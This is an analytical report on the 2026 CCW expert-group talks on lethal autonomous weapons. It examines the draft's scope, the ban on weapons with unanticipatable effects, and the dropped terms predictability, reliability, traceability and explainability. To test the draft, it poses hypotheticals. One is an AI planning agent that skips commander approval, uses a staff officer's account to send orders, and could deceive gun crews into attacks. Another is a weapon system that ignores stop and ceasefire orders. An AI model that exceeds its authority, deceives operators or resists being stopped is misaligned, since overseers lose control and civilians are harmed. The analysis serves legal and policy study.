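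The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL, fears that armies' anti-personnel systems will spread to law enforcement. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and that such weapons would probably fail to meet this standard.

On 31 August, France argued that excluding weapons from the draft's characterisation does not create a legal void, because international humanitarian law (IHL) still applies to them. The chair agreed. They are right about attacks, because a gun crew that follows bad software advice has the same duties as one that follows a bad map. IHL is much less useful when software causes harm without an attack.

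### A planning agent that exceeds its orders

Suppose a brigade's staff use an AI agent, built on a general-purpose model, to schedule transport and draft orders. They ask it for a plan to move an air-defence battery away from a town and tell it to wait for the commander's approval. Training has rewarded the agent for completed moves, so it sends the order without waiting, using a staff officer's account. By the time the staff notice, the battery is on the road and cannot return before an air raid kills people in the town.

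The agent acted against its operators' intentions and they could not correct it in time, so this was a loss of control. But the agent was not a LAWS, because it had no means of firing; the enemy carried out the only attack.

The agent might pick a target from surveillance video and send the coordinates to a gun crew, who fire believing that an officer chose them. The agent would then have deceived people into an attack, but the draft would still not cover it. That changes only if the agent can send coordinates to armed drones that strike on receipt. The agent and the drones together can then identify, select and engage a target, so under a capability test they are a LAWS, even if nobody authorised the agent to use the link. Whether paragraph 25 applies therefore depends on what the agent is connected to, though the defect in the agent may be the same in every case.

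### Civilian AI law

The AI Act, the European Union's general civilian law on artificial intelligence, does not cover the brigade's planning software, because it exempts systems that people supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to private contractors as well as armies. If a company also sells the software to a rescue service, that version has to comply, but the army's use remains exempt.

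The Act's separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models might still matter, because the military exemption refers to AI systems, not to models. The makers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. If the brigade's agent runs on a model that is also on sale in Europe, those duties apply to the model's maker. They could lead the maker to find and correct the tendency to exceed orders before any army uses the model. But they would not require the brigade to tell anyone what happened, and the maker may never learn of an incident on a classified network.

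The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which is also open to countries outside Europe, offers even less. It excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists an event on security exceptions and "military AI beyond weapons" that PEACEMOMO and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung held alongside the Geneva talks on 1 September. Only the army's own regulations, its contract with the supplier and national law still apply to the planning agent.

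### How wide the scope should be

The first argument for a narrow scope is that it makes consensus easier. "Every word added is a possible bone of contention," the chair told delegates, and he reminded them that paragraph 25 only had to characterise LAWS, not protect civilians or secure human control. The CCW exists to restrict particular weapons, and software that schedules trucks is not a weapon. A wider text would also have to suit more systems, and states would probably have accepted only weaker duties in return. A rule that suits a drone hunting for vehicles among farms may be wrong for a gun that defends a warship against missiles. Czechia wanted to exclude air and missile defences, which have to react within seconds.

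These would be good reasons to leave logistics software to another forum, if one existed. They are weaker reasons for the exception for preselected targets, because a homing missile that uses machine learning to recognise targets can make the same error as a drone that searches for its own targets. The ICRC urged states not to reduce the scope of the characterisation, and Ireland and Brazil wanted to narrow the exception. States could revisit the question, because under subparagraph (c) the characterisation is without prejudice to future understandings.

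The draft's scope covers loss of control through learned error much better than loss of control through goal-directed misbehaviour. When a learned recogniser chooses a weapon's targets, paragraph 25 covers the recogniser and the weapon together. But armies can also use general-purpose agents for planning, supply and cyber operations without connecting them to a weapon, and neither paragraph 25 nor the two European instruments regulate these uses.

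## The ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited

A state that has a LAWS, as paragraph 25 characterises it, must still establish whether it may use the weapon. The draft addresses this in a short list of prohibitions. Paragraph 32 matters most for loss of control because its prohibition depends on a weapon's effects, regardless of their cause.

### Where to draw the line between the tiers

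Most governments at the talks favour a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They have not always proposed banning the same weapons.

In May 2021, the ICRC called on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on the use of all others. Proposals that France and Germany developed with other European governments in 2021 and 2022 would have outlawed weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

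Among weapons that use learned systems, the unpredictable ones are not always the ones outside human control. A drone that mistakes a fire engine for a launcher can be unpredictable even if an attentive crew can call it back at any time. A system that ignores orders to stop is outside human control, even if a careful engineer could have predicted that it would do so from the scoring rule its developers wrote to train it.

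Digital Watch reports that the November 2024 draft of the rolling text also prohibited using systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 this prohibition had become a statement that such control "is needed", followed by measures that states "should" take, while the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited remained.

The two-tier structure is less controversial. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 3 September 2026 Switzerland named the two tiers as one of its three tests for the final draft. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States adopted the same tests and thought the draft met the two-tier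 test. Its remaining doubts were about whether the draft stated the law correctly.

### The prohibitions

| Paragraph on 2 September 2026 | What it would forbid | Main objections that week |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Using LAWS that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot comply with IHL for another reason | Russia and the United States wanted different wording |
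| 32 | Using LAWS whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited | The United States called it unclear and duplicative; Israel wanted to delete "anticipated" |
| 33 | Making civilians or civilian objects the object of an attack | Several states wanted wording closer to existing treaties |
| 34 | Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | Russia, Israel and Türkiye wanted to delete it |

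Paragraph 31 applies "in all circumstances", so it covers only weapons that have no lawful use anywhere. Few weapons that rely on machine learning would qualify, because even one that recognises targets very poorly might be lawful against warships on a stretch of sea with no other vessels.

Paragraph 33 concerns what people aim at. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, the United States said that LAWS are not persons and so "do not have an object of attack". It proposed referring to attacks "by means of" LAWS, and Britain supported the change. On that reading, nobody breaks the rule when software selects a fire engine as a target by itself, because no person chose to attack it.

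Paragraph 32 of the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS prohibits the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". The last phrase makes the ban depend on where and when a weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself, so the same drone could be lawful over open desert and unlawful over farmland an hour later.

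The verb appears to have changed before adoption, from "it is prohibited" to "must not be used". Russia had asked the chair for this change. Norway thought the two phrases logically equivalent but wanted to keep "prohibited" because it reflects the two tiers most clearly. The evidence for the change is a statement on 4 September in which Türkiye, according to the United Nations transcript, counted paragraph 32 among the provisions that use "must". That statement does not show whether the word "anticipated" stayed in the text. Human Rights Watch does not include the word in its list of what the final text lost, which is weak evidence that it stayed.

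### What "anticipated" adds to existing law

Paragraph 32 comes from the ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I. The relevant part covers weapons "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". The draft repeats this wording almost exactly, but adds "anticipated" and refers to IHL instead of the Protocol, which suits states that never joined the Protocol.

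Israel objected to the addition. It said that IHL requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm to civilians, using the information reasonably available before the attack, but does not prohibit a weapon on the ground that its effects cannot be anticipated. Israel also considered a rule against unexpected effects impossible to implement, since unexpected things often happen on a battlefield.

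The United States objected for almost the opposite reason, saying that paragraph 32 duplicated paragraph 35, under which states may use LAWS only in accordance with IHL. The United States could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects, but would not support a new prohibition on something that existing prohibitions already cover. If Israel is right that paragraph 32 creates a new standard, it does not just duplicate paragraph 35. The American objection makes more sense as a concern about drafting, since lawyers tend to assume that a differently worded rule has a different meaning.

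The ICRC defended the paragraph, saying it "reflects and operationalizes" the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Austria said the paragraph fully reflects existing obligations. On duplication, the ICRC pointed to the CCW's protocol on mines, which restates general rules in one article and adds specific restrictions on mines and booby traps in the next four. But the ICRC's defence also relied on the provision about predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the adopted text dropped all four terms.

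Israel is right that Article 51(4) does not contain the word "anticipated". But proportionality already depends on the expected harm, which nobody can estimate without some idea of what the weapon will do. As Israel describes existing law, a commander with poor information makes the best estimate possible and may then attack. Paragraph 32 adds that a commander who cannot make an adequate estimate may not use the weapon.

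On 2 September Russia proposed adding a passage to paragraph 32 that would have named loss of control in the ban's text. The passage, taken from the group's 2019 report, lists risks that states should consider while designing, developing, testing and deploying LAWS, including "risk of loss of control of the system". Acquisition by terrorists is a separate item on the list, so the phrase probably means more than theft. But a week after the session, Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript.

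The addition would have been weak, because states would only have had to consider the risk "as appropriate", and nobody defined it. It would still have directed governments to consider loss of control before a weapon reached the battlefield. The addition was probably dropped, since the adopted text no longer mentions design and development.

### The four test cases

The ban does not cover **operator error**. The drone's effects were easy to anticipate and limit, but the crew entered the wrong coordinates. The rules on precautions cover that mistake.

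A **malfunction** usually falls outside the ban too. Engineers can measure how often infrared sensors wear out, and an army can inspect them on a schedule, so the remaining risk is known. But the ban does apply if a technician reports a worn sensor and a commander sends the drone anyway, because nobody can predict what the sensor will identify as a launch tube.

The disputed word, "anticipated", matters most for the **learned error**. Until someone discovers that the recogniser relies on treelines, the crew expects it to strike launchers and has no reason to expect it to strike a fire engine. If the text includes "anticipated", there is a good argument that using this drone in wooded country is unlawful. If it doesn't, a state could reply that the effects can be limited because the crew only had to keep the drone away from forests, even though nobody knew this.

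Once the army discovers the treeline cue, the drone becomes fairly predictable, but the army still has to limit its effects by retraining the recogniser or keeping the drone away from forests with civilian traffic. The ban on weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" seems to apply if either is impossible. Israel assumes this reading in its complaint about an extra requirement, and Article 51(4) already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited. The wording could in theory mean that the ban applies only if both are impossible, but that would exempt a drone with a known and uncontrollable tendency to hit fire engines.

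**Goal-directed misbehaviour** is the clearest of the four examples of loss of control, but the ban does not clearly cover it. The system keeps attacking rocket launchers after the ceasefire. The launchers are still military objectives, and if no civilians are near them, the attacks are not indiscriminate. Paragraph 32 covers only the effects that IHL requires an attacker to limit, and a broken ceasefire is not obviously one of them.

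The ban could cover a system that does not respond to orders to stop, because its crew cannot meet their duty to call off an attack on the wrong target. IHL requires only feasible precautions, and nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell is in the air for about a minute, while a system that plans its own missions may operate for hours, and the longer it operates, the more likely civilians are to turn up. The ban therefore probably applies to long missions in populated areas, but not to the same system hunting launchers in an empty desert, even though the crew has lost just as much control of it.

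### Whose anticipation counts

Paragraph 32 does not specify who must be able to anticipate the effects. If the crew must be able to do so without help, the ban would cover many weapons, because few soldiers could explain how a recogniser works. Few could explain a missile's guidance system either, and they rely on the manual for that.

If effects count as anticipatable whenever anyone at all could anticipate them, the ban would cover very little. An engineer could have found the treeline cue by blanking out the vehicles in the test images, as Shaya did with radar pictures. The drone's behaviour would then count as anticipatable, and the ban would not cover it even if the army using it had never run the test.

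The most sensible test is whether the people responsible for using the weapon can anticipate its effects with the information that their state has or could reasonably get. The December draft supports this, since its measure on anticipating effects refers to "those responsible for their use". Pakistan's reading of the draft also fits. It said that a person must judge from the anticipated effects whether an attack will comply with IHL, which is possible only if someone can anticipate the system's behaviour.

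On this interpretation, the ban can prevent harm. A commander who has test results only from open country cannot anticipate what the drone's recogniser will do in a forest, so the ban forbids sending the drone there, even if it would have performed perfectly. The ban would in effect require testing in the surroundings where the drone will be used, although the paragraph does not state this requirement.

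Networks make effects harder to anticipate. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that when networked sensors, software and weapons form one LAWS, which part finds a target and which part validates it may change with the circumstances. A commander could have good test results for every target-recognition component in the network and still not know which one will supply the next target.

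### Weapons that fail rarely but badly

No weapon works perfectly, so paragraph 32 must allow some failures, or it would ban artillery. The December draft sets no maximum failure rate, although the CCW's mines protocol does. Under the 1996 version, at most 10% of anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Ireland cited that protocol's engineering parameters as evidence that CCW rules can go beyond general IHL.

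A similar number for recognisers would mean little without a description of where the army will use them. Suppose a drone's recogniser makes mistakes only when civilian vehicles are parked near a forest. If this is the case in 2% of its attacks, and it picks the wrong target in a quarter of those, its overall error rate is only 0.5%, but its error rate in those conditions is 25%. Because paragraph 32 refers to the circumstances of use, the 25% figure is the relevant one for an attack in those conditions, and an army could not defend the attack by quoting the average.

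So a weapon that performs well nearly everywhere can be subject to both tiers. If the army knows where the weapon fails, the ban applies there. Elsewhere, the army may use it within the draft's limits on targets, area and duration.

The draft helps much less when nobody knows what triggers the failure. Suppose that, for unknown reasons, a drone destroys a bus carrying 40 people in one of every 10,000 attacks. That averages 0.004 deaths per attack, which would hardly affect a commander's judgement about proportionality. But an army that carries out 10,000 attacks has a 63% chance of hitting at least one bus, if the failures are independent. Under IHL, each attack is judged separately, so no single commander has to answer for the total deaths.

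A state could argue that it has anticipated the effects of this drone because it knows the drone's error rate. The opposing argument is that knowing the rate is not enough if the crew cannot tell which attack will go wrong and so cannot take precautions against it. The second argument fits the purpose of the paragraph better, but it would also apply to ordinary artillery, since a gunner can't tell which shell will be defective. However, a defective shell usually lands near its target, while a recogniser's mistake can send an accurate missile into a bus several kilometres away. Delegations did not resolve this in the debate on 2 September.

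If testing never revealed the failure, the ban has no practical effect until the weapon first hits a bus. The use may have been unlawful from the start, but nobody could have known.

### What a ban on use leaves out

Paragraph 34, which the chair removed on 3 September, would have applied earlier in a weapon's life. The December version allowed states to keep the minimum number of these weapons necessary for training and developing countermeasures. India noted that a later draft had dropped this exception, and South Korea, Canada and Sweden wanted the rules to allow such uses.

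Other states objected to the principle. Türkiye argued that IHL governs the use of weapons, and that bans on making them belong in treaties on particular weapons, such as those on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. Russia thought the paragraph made no sense alongside the one on legal reviews, because a state that reviews its weapons properly would never build an unlawful one. Norway replied that the two work together, because the review establishes that a weapon is unlawful and the ban stops the state from manufacturing it. Russia's argument also holds only if reviews catch every unlawful weapon, and they may well miss a learned error that standard tests do not reveal.

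According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was meant to be as absolute as the bans in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Australia could accept the paragraph if later negotiations settled the exceptions. The chair had found no verb that everyone could accept and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Belgium joined Austria and Brazil in regretting the deletion.

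Deleting the paragraph mattered less for loss of control than it might seem. The paragraph covered only weapons that could never comply with IHL, so it would not have covered a drone that was unpredictable in forests but safe in deserts. It also applied only from manufacture onward. Norway explained that the drafters had chosen the word "manufacture" carefully, so that states could still design and develop small quantities for testing. Under the paragraph, developers could therefore have kept training a system that ignored orders to stop.

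A good reason not to ban development on the same terms as use is that such a ban would stop nearly all work on learned weapons, including work on making them safer. Almost every learned system is unpredictable early in its training, and engineers make it more predictable by testing and retraining it.

A ban on use alone, by contrast, covers too little. Suppose developers find that their mission-planning system ignores a simulated order to stop in one run out of ten. A simulation is not an attack, so they have not broken paragraph 32. The government may store, copy and sell the system, and paragraph 32 does not require it to tell the buyer about the test. Armenia had asked for states to assess the risks before transferring LAWS, and on 3 September it regretted that the revised draft did not address this.

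India had argued that the manufacturing ban was largely unnecessary because the draft's last paragraph already directed states to take the elements into account in design and development. The draft no longer contains the ban or the references to design and development, so it also lacks the substitute India relied on.

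## How predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability entered the draft

Under paragraph 32, the use of a weapon is lawful only if people can anticipate its effects, but the paragraph contains no measures to make that possible. Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft contained such a measure, under which states should ensure that LAWS are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Roughly, people can tell in advance what a predictable system will do, and a reliable system does it consistently. People can reconstruct afterwards what a traceable system did, and they can understand why an explainable system did it. States never agreed on exact definitions, and none of the four words seems to have reached the adopted report.

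The fullest record of the debate is a set of transcripts that the United Nations produces with automatic speech recognition. They are not official records, and the software often writes "laws" or "loss" for LAWS. Many delegates also spoke through interpreters. Because the dispute is over four adjectives, it matters that a quoted word may not be the one the delegate chose.

### From a list of topics to a paragraph

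The expert group's 2019 report listed predictability, explainability and reliability among possible characteristics of autonomous weapons that might need clarification. The same list included the ability to redefine or modify goals. These were only topics for discussion, and the group's guiding principles of that year did not use the terms predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability.

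Traceability was not on the list, but it was already familiar in military AI policy. The US Department of Defense adopted "traceable" and "reliable" as two of its five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes reliability, explainability and traceability. According to France, the proposal to require systems to be only "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable comes from the expert group's 2023 report.

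Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists full drafts of the rolling text from 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, and revisions of single parts from March and September 2025. France later welcomed the "reintroduction" of the four terms, so they had been in the text at some point in this period and were then removed. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 did not contain them, although its measure on anticipating effects kept some of their substance.

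The chair presented the changes in the rolling text to observers, including campaign groups, at an online consultation on 28 January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). At the March session, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, objected to the opening words of the part on the life cycle, which said states should take the measures "in addition to their legal obligations". The coalition wanted that phrase deleted because it believes the text should become binding law.

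The terms were back in the draft by the summer. UNODA lists a new rolling text of 5 June and a draft final report of 7 July. The ICRC wrote in August that paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the operation and functioning of LAWS. It urged states to keep the paragraph, including the requirement that the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable".

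The paragraph's number then changed almost daily. The provision on legal reviews, which came just before it, is a useful point of reference.

| Version | Legal reviews | Paragraph on the four terms | Terms in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Part IV | None | None |
| Draft final report, 7 July 2026 | 38 | 39(c) | All four, with "adequately" |
| Chair's August suggestions, debated on 2 September | 39 | 40(c) | All four, without "adequately" |
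| Revised draft, 3 September | 38 | 39(c) | "Adequately reliable", predictable, traceable |
| Adopted report, 4 September | Probably 37 | Probably 38, without the terms | Apparently none |

### The chair's August changes

In early August the chair circulated suggested changes to the July draft, including two to this paragraph. He removed "adequately", which he considered ambiguous, and extended the predictability requirement to cover a system's effects as well as its operation. Under the new wording, LAWS should identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and their functioning and effects should be predictable, explainable and traceable.

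Adding effects to the paragraph made it more useful against learned errors. In the test case of the drone that takes a treeline as a sign of a rocket launcher, the recogniser consistently gives the same answer for the same kind of scene. A state could show this with test results and call the recogniser's operation predictable. It would be much harder for the state to call the drone's effects predictable if nobody knew that the drone would strike a fire engine beside a forest.

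Removing "adequately" cost the paragraph support, because several governments that liked the four terms were unwilling to accept them without a qualifier.

### The case for the four terms

Pakistan gave the most complete defence of the four concepts on 2 September. The draft's provision on human judgement requires people to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that its use will comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan argued that people can do this only if the system's behaviour is predictable, and that their judgement is meaningful only if the system is reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as predicted. Later provisions require states to hold individuals accountable and to investigate incidents. Pakistan said that neither is possible after an attack without traceability and explainability, and called the four concepts "the load-bearing connection"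 between human control and accountability.

The chair made the same argument in reply to Türkiye, which had said it is unsettled how individual criminal responsibility applies when no human intervenes in identifying and engaging a target. He said this difficulty was exactly why the draft contained terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability.

Pakistan's argument works better for some of the terms than for others. Nobody can judge an attack beforehand without some prediction of what the weapon will do. Investigators also need records. If a drone destroys a fire engine and saves neither the image nor the label its software assigned, they may never learn whether the sensor or the recogniser was at fault. But a good log could show who launched the drone, where and with what settings, even if no engineer could explain why the recogniser chose the fire engine. An explanation would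 matter more for deciding whether the developers should have found the problem and for fixing it in other drones.

Brazil similarly derived predictability and reliability from the duty to anticipate and limit the effects of weapons, and considered explainability and traceability fundamental to accountability. The ICRC called all four "bridging concepts" that help users comply with IHL. Ukraine thought requiring predictability and reliability was common sense, since any responsible commander wants both in a weapon.

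Ireland wanted the words in the text, even if imperfectly drafted, so that negotiators could carry them into the next stage of the talks. Under the consensus rule, anything left out would be harder to put back.

### Undefined terms

Russia said it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability mean or how to apply them in practice. It offered to work on definitions, but would not accept the terms without them. The United Arab Emirates supported the aim of predictable and reliable systems, but pointed out that these terms have no agreed technical or legal definition. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable". It had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which are not terms of IHL and whose consequences for weapon design were unclear.

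The debate gave these governments some support, at least on traceability. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Britain said that the term generally means being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the "decision logic" behind its outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Britain thought this so close to explainability that the text could refer to explainability alone. Pakistan wanted traceability mainly to establish accountability. India, despite its reservations about the word, asked for "proper tracing and record keeping" to keep LAWS from terrorists. A drone whose serial number is in a stock register would be traceable in India's sense, but investigators could not use the register to work out why the drone attacked a fire engine.

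Norway replied that the concepts gave enough guidance for a set of elements, and that nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept. This is a reasonable answer for a text that is only a basis for later work. It is less convincing for an army that wants to apply the text now, because it has to know which records to keep.

On 3 September Nottingham University, which attended as an observer, proposed definitions, according to the United Nations transcript:

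- Traceability refers to recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviours.
- Reliability refers to the probability that LAWS function correctly and have their anticipated effects.
- Predictability refers to reliably anticipating outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use.
- Explainability refers to understanding inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under the same conditions.

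These would have answered part of Russia's complaint, but they came a day before the session was due to end. No delegation discussed them when the group reached the paragraph that afternoon.

### How much predictability is enough

Türkiye objected that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". It said that without "adequately", the paragraph could amount to demanding a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. France similarly said that because these weapons will include machine learning, total explainability may not always be possible or even necessary. It wanted "adequately" before "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", and Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier.

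Norway saw no need for a qualifier, since nobody interpreting the paragraph in good faith would expect certainty, but it was willing to consider the French wording. Pakistan said the next day that it was not seeking absolute predictability either and was open to any qualifier. Supporters and critics of the paragraph were therefore close to agreement on this point.

The word "adequately" remains a difficulty, because an army could declare almost any test result adequate if the text doesn't define what the result must be adequate for. Australia's version was the most useful because it supplied a purpose. Australia wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that their functioning and effects comply with IHL. Under that wording, as with paragraph 32, test results from open country would not be adequate for an attack in a forest.

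### The tie to the rules on attack

The United States objected to the whole paragraph, beginning with its opening sentence, under which states should ensure that people understand a system's capabilities, limitations and effects. It said IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. It was willing to use some of the four terms if the text explained how they relate to distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Its proposed replacement used only one of them, reliability. States would have had to test LAWS "to assess the reliability" of the targeting functions, so that people could understand the weapons and use them in compliance with the rules on attack.

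Israel wanted LAWS to operate in a "sufficiently predictable and reliable manner" and wanted the rest deleted. It was concerned that requiring predictable effects implied more certainty than IHL demands, and it objected to the word "anticipated" in paragraph 32 for the same reason. China proposed deleting "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", saying that the rules should not interfere too deeply in countries' domestic affairs.

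Utrecht University's delegate, who also spoke for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, disputed the claim that predictability has no basis in existing law. No treaty lists it as a separate requirement, but the duties to take precautions and to assess proportionality presume that attackers can foresee the effects of an attack. Switzerland made the same argument a day later and added that a paragraph using "should" can go beyond IHL anyway.

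Pakistan and Ireland were open to linking the paragraph more closely to compliance with IHL. That link would probably have helped with consensus but somewhat weakened the paragraph's coverage of loss of control. If predictability matters only as a means of obeying the rules on attack, the paragraph has the same gap as paragraph 32 and may not cover a system that ignores a ceasefire in an empty desert.

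The positions on 2 September differed from word to word:

| Delegation | Predictable | Reliable | Traceable | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| France | Keep with "adequately" | Keep | Keep with "adequately" | Keep with "adequately" |
| Britain | Keep with "sufficiently" | Keep | Cover through "explainable" | Keep |
| India | Open to rewording | Open to rewording | Reservations | Reservations |
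| Israel | Keep for functions, not effects | Keep with "sufficiently" | Delete | Delete |
| Russia | Define first | No specific objection | Define first | Define first |
| China | Delete | No objection | Delete | Delete |
| United States | Leave out | Keep as an aim of testing | Leave out | Leave out |

Reliability was the least controversial of the four terms. As another option, South Korea suggested moving the terms to a separate paragraph with a weaker verb, such as "are encouraged to", to keep the concepts in the draft.

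### The revision of 3 September and the final text

The chair's next draft, circulated on the morning of 3 September, was a compromise. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed parts of IHL or as having a shared interpretation, but he kept the paragraph because many others attached great importance to it. The paragraph's opening sentence had required states to ensure that people understand a system. He considered this difficult to do, so he changed the sentence to require only that the system "can be understood".

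The chair removed "explainable" from subparagraph (c), although Britain wanted to keep it, and retained the word that Britain wanted to drop. LAWS now had to operate in an "adequately reliable manner", and their functioning and effects had to be predictable and traceable. The chair had restored "adequately", but only for reliability. Türkiye repeated its objection, noting that "predictable" had moved to the second half of the sentence, where it had no qualifier.

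According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the United States preferred to delete the subparagraph and said that keeping the concepts would take "quite a bit more work". Israel supported deletion and singled out "traceable". Pakistan, Austria and Chile regretted the loss of explainability but wanted to keep what was left. Peru said the paragraph was already a compromise and that if others wanted to delete more of it, Peru would want "explainable" back. With six delegations still waiting to speak, the chair said he assumed none of them had "a magic solution" and set the subparagraph aside.

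He returned to the subject in public only after the report's adoption. UNODA's programme shows no formal session on the morning of 4 September, and his statement that afternoon was about paragraph 25. His summary for the preparatory meeting, in the United Nations transcript, is consistent with Human Rights Watch's report that all four terms are gone. He mentioned none of them in the summary, only that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood", which is very close to the opening sentence of the 3 September paragraph. Most likely, that sentence was kept and subparagraph (c) was removed.

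It is unclear from the public debate who insisted on the deletion. The United States and Israel had asked for it, but Russia and China had also objected to three of the four terms. The deletion of "reliability" is more surprising, since nobody had opposed that word as such. Perhaps delegations thought the testing provision covered it, or they had no time to keep one word from a disputed sentence.

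### What other paragraphs still carry

Utrecht University had prepared for this outcome. On 2 September its delegate accepted that uncertainty about what the terms meant was a valid concern, but thought it better to spread their substance across the text than to list the four terms in one subparagraph. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate then went through the draft to show how much of that substance it already contained.

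Predictability was in paragraph 32, because anticipating effects essentially means predicting them. Reliability was in the provisions on testing, on bias and on keeping a system's performance stable. Explainability was partly in the requirement that people can understand a system's use and effects, and partly in a later measure on making its capabilities and limitations understandable to users. Traceability was the least represented of the four. It would be most useful in the provision on investigating incidents, so the delegate proposed adding a sentence there that states should keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to "recount and review" how LAWS functioned.

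This mapping is a good guide to what the deletion removed. Predictability was affected least, because the ban on unanticipated effects still covers it, though fully only if the word "anticipated" stayed in paragraph 32. Reliability is also covered indirectly, because an army that tests a weapon properly will measure how consistently it performs.

The substitute for explainability is weaker. A commander can understand from test results that a drone finds 95 out of 100 launchers without anyone knowing that it relies on treelines. In that sense the drone's use and effects "can be understood", at least in the test area, even though the reasons for its successes and mistakes are unknown.

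Of the four properties, traceability lost the most in the revised draft of 3 September, which did not include the sentence on logs. No delegation raised that sentence when the group discussed the provision on incidents that afternoon. Britain noted that the provision no longer mentioned investigation, reporting or appropriate action, which left internal mechanisms without a stated purpose, and suggested mechanisms "for addressing incidents". On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Utrecht's sentence on logs would not have required that, since it concerned records that a state keeps for its own use.

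The proposal was modest, but it would have helped in both of the test cases that involve learning. If several drones from the same fleet destroyed civilian vehicles near forests, an army could compare the images in their logs and notice that they all showed trees. In the ceasefire case, a log would show that the system received the order to stop but carried on, which would rule out a broken radio. Logs cannot prevent the first wrong strike, but without them an army may treat each later strike as a separate accident.

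### Whether anyone had misbehaviour in mind

Türkiye and France said that machine learning makes perfect predictability or explainability impossible, and gave this as a reason to soften the requirement. In the debates of 2 and 3 September, nobody described a weapon that works as built, follows its instructions in every test and then pursues something its makers never intended.

Italy came closest when it said that understanding how an autonomous system "reaches an outcome" helps developers and users identify and correct biases, and that traceability and explainability help prevent unintended engagements. That would apply to the recogniser that relies on treelines, because someone who examined how it reached its answer might discover the false cue. Armenia linked reliability to testing and to safeguards against "malfunction and unintended outcomes". "Unintended outcomes" could include misbehaviour,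 but Armenia did not explain the phrase.

The words "loss of control" did come up in a different part of the text. On 3 September Russia again proposed adding the 2019 list of risks to paragraph 32. South Korea thought the passage worth considering, but as a replacement for the draft's last paragraph, because it dealt specifically with design, development and testing. Neither government connected it with the four terms. Russia wanted three of those terms defined before it would accept them.

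The main concern was compliance with the law of targeting. Pakistan, Brazil, Switzerland and the ICRC defended the terms as ways to judge attacks beforehand or assign responsibility afterwards. But the wording was broader than their reasons for it. A requirement that a system's functioning and effects be predictable applies whether unexpected behaviour comes from a loose wire, a misleading cue in the input or a badly chosen training objective.

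Reliability, the term with the fewest opponents, would have helped least with loss of control, because a system that ignores every order to stop is behaving consistently. Nottingham University defines reliability as the probability of correct function, so ignoring the order would count as a failure only if someone had specified that correct function includes obeying it. The university's definition of predictability would have been more useful, even though it is limited to foreseeable conditions of use, because an army can foresee that its drones will fly near forests and that a war may stop while they are in the air.

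## What the four terms would require of a learned system

An engineer who has to show that a weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable needs a way to measure each property and has to know what each measurement leaves out. The definitions that Nottingham University offered on 3 September are a good starting point. According to the United Nations transcript, the university also thought the draft listed the terms in the wrong order for putting them into practice, and wanted traceability first, then reliability, predictability and explainability. That order suits engineering work because counting failures requires records, and forecasts are usually based on failure counts.

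| Term | Working definition | How to measure it | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | People can reconstruct what the system sensed, which orders it received and what it did | The share of past missions that an outside team can replay from the records | The reasons for the behaviour; anything lost with the weapon |
| Reliability | The probability that the system does what its specification asks, in stated conditions | Failures in a large number of independent trials | Conditions absent from the trials; a wrong specification |
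| Predictability | How well the people responsible can forecast the system's behaviour and effects | Written forecasts compared with results | New conditions; correct forecasts made for the wrong reason |
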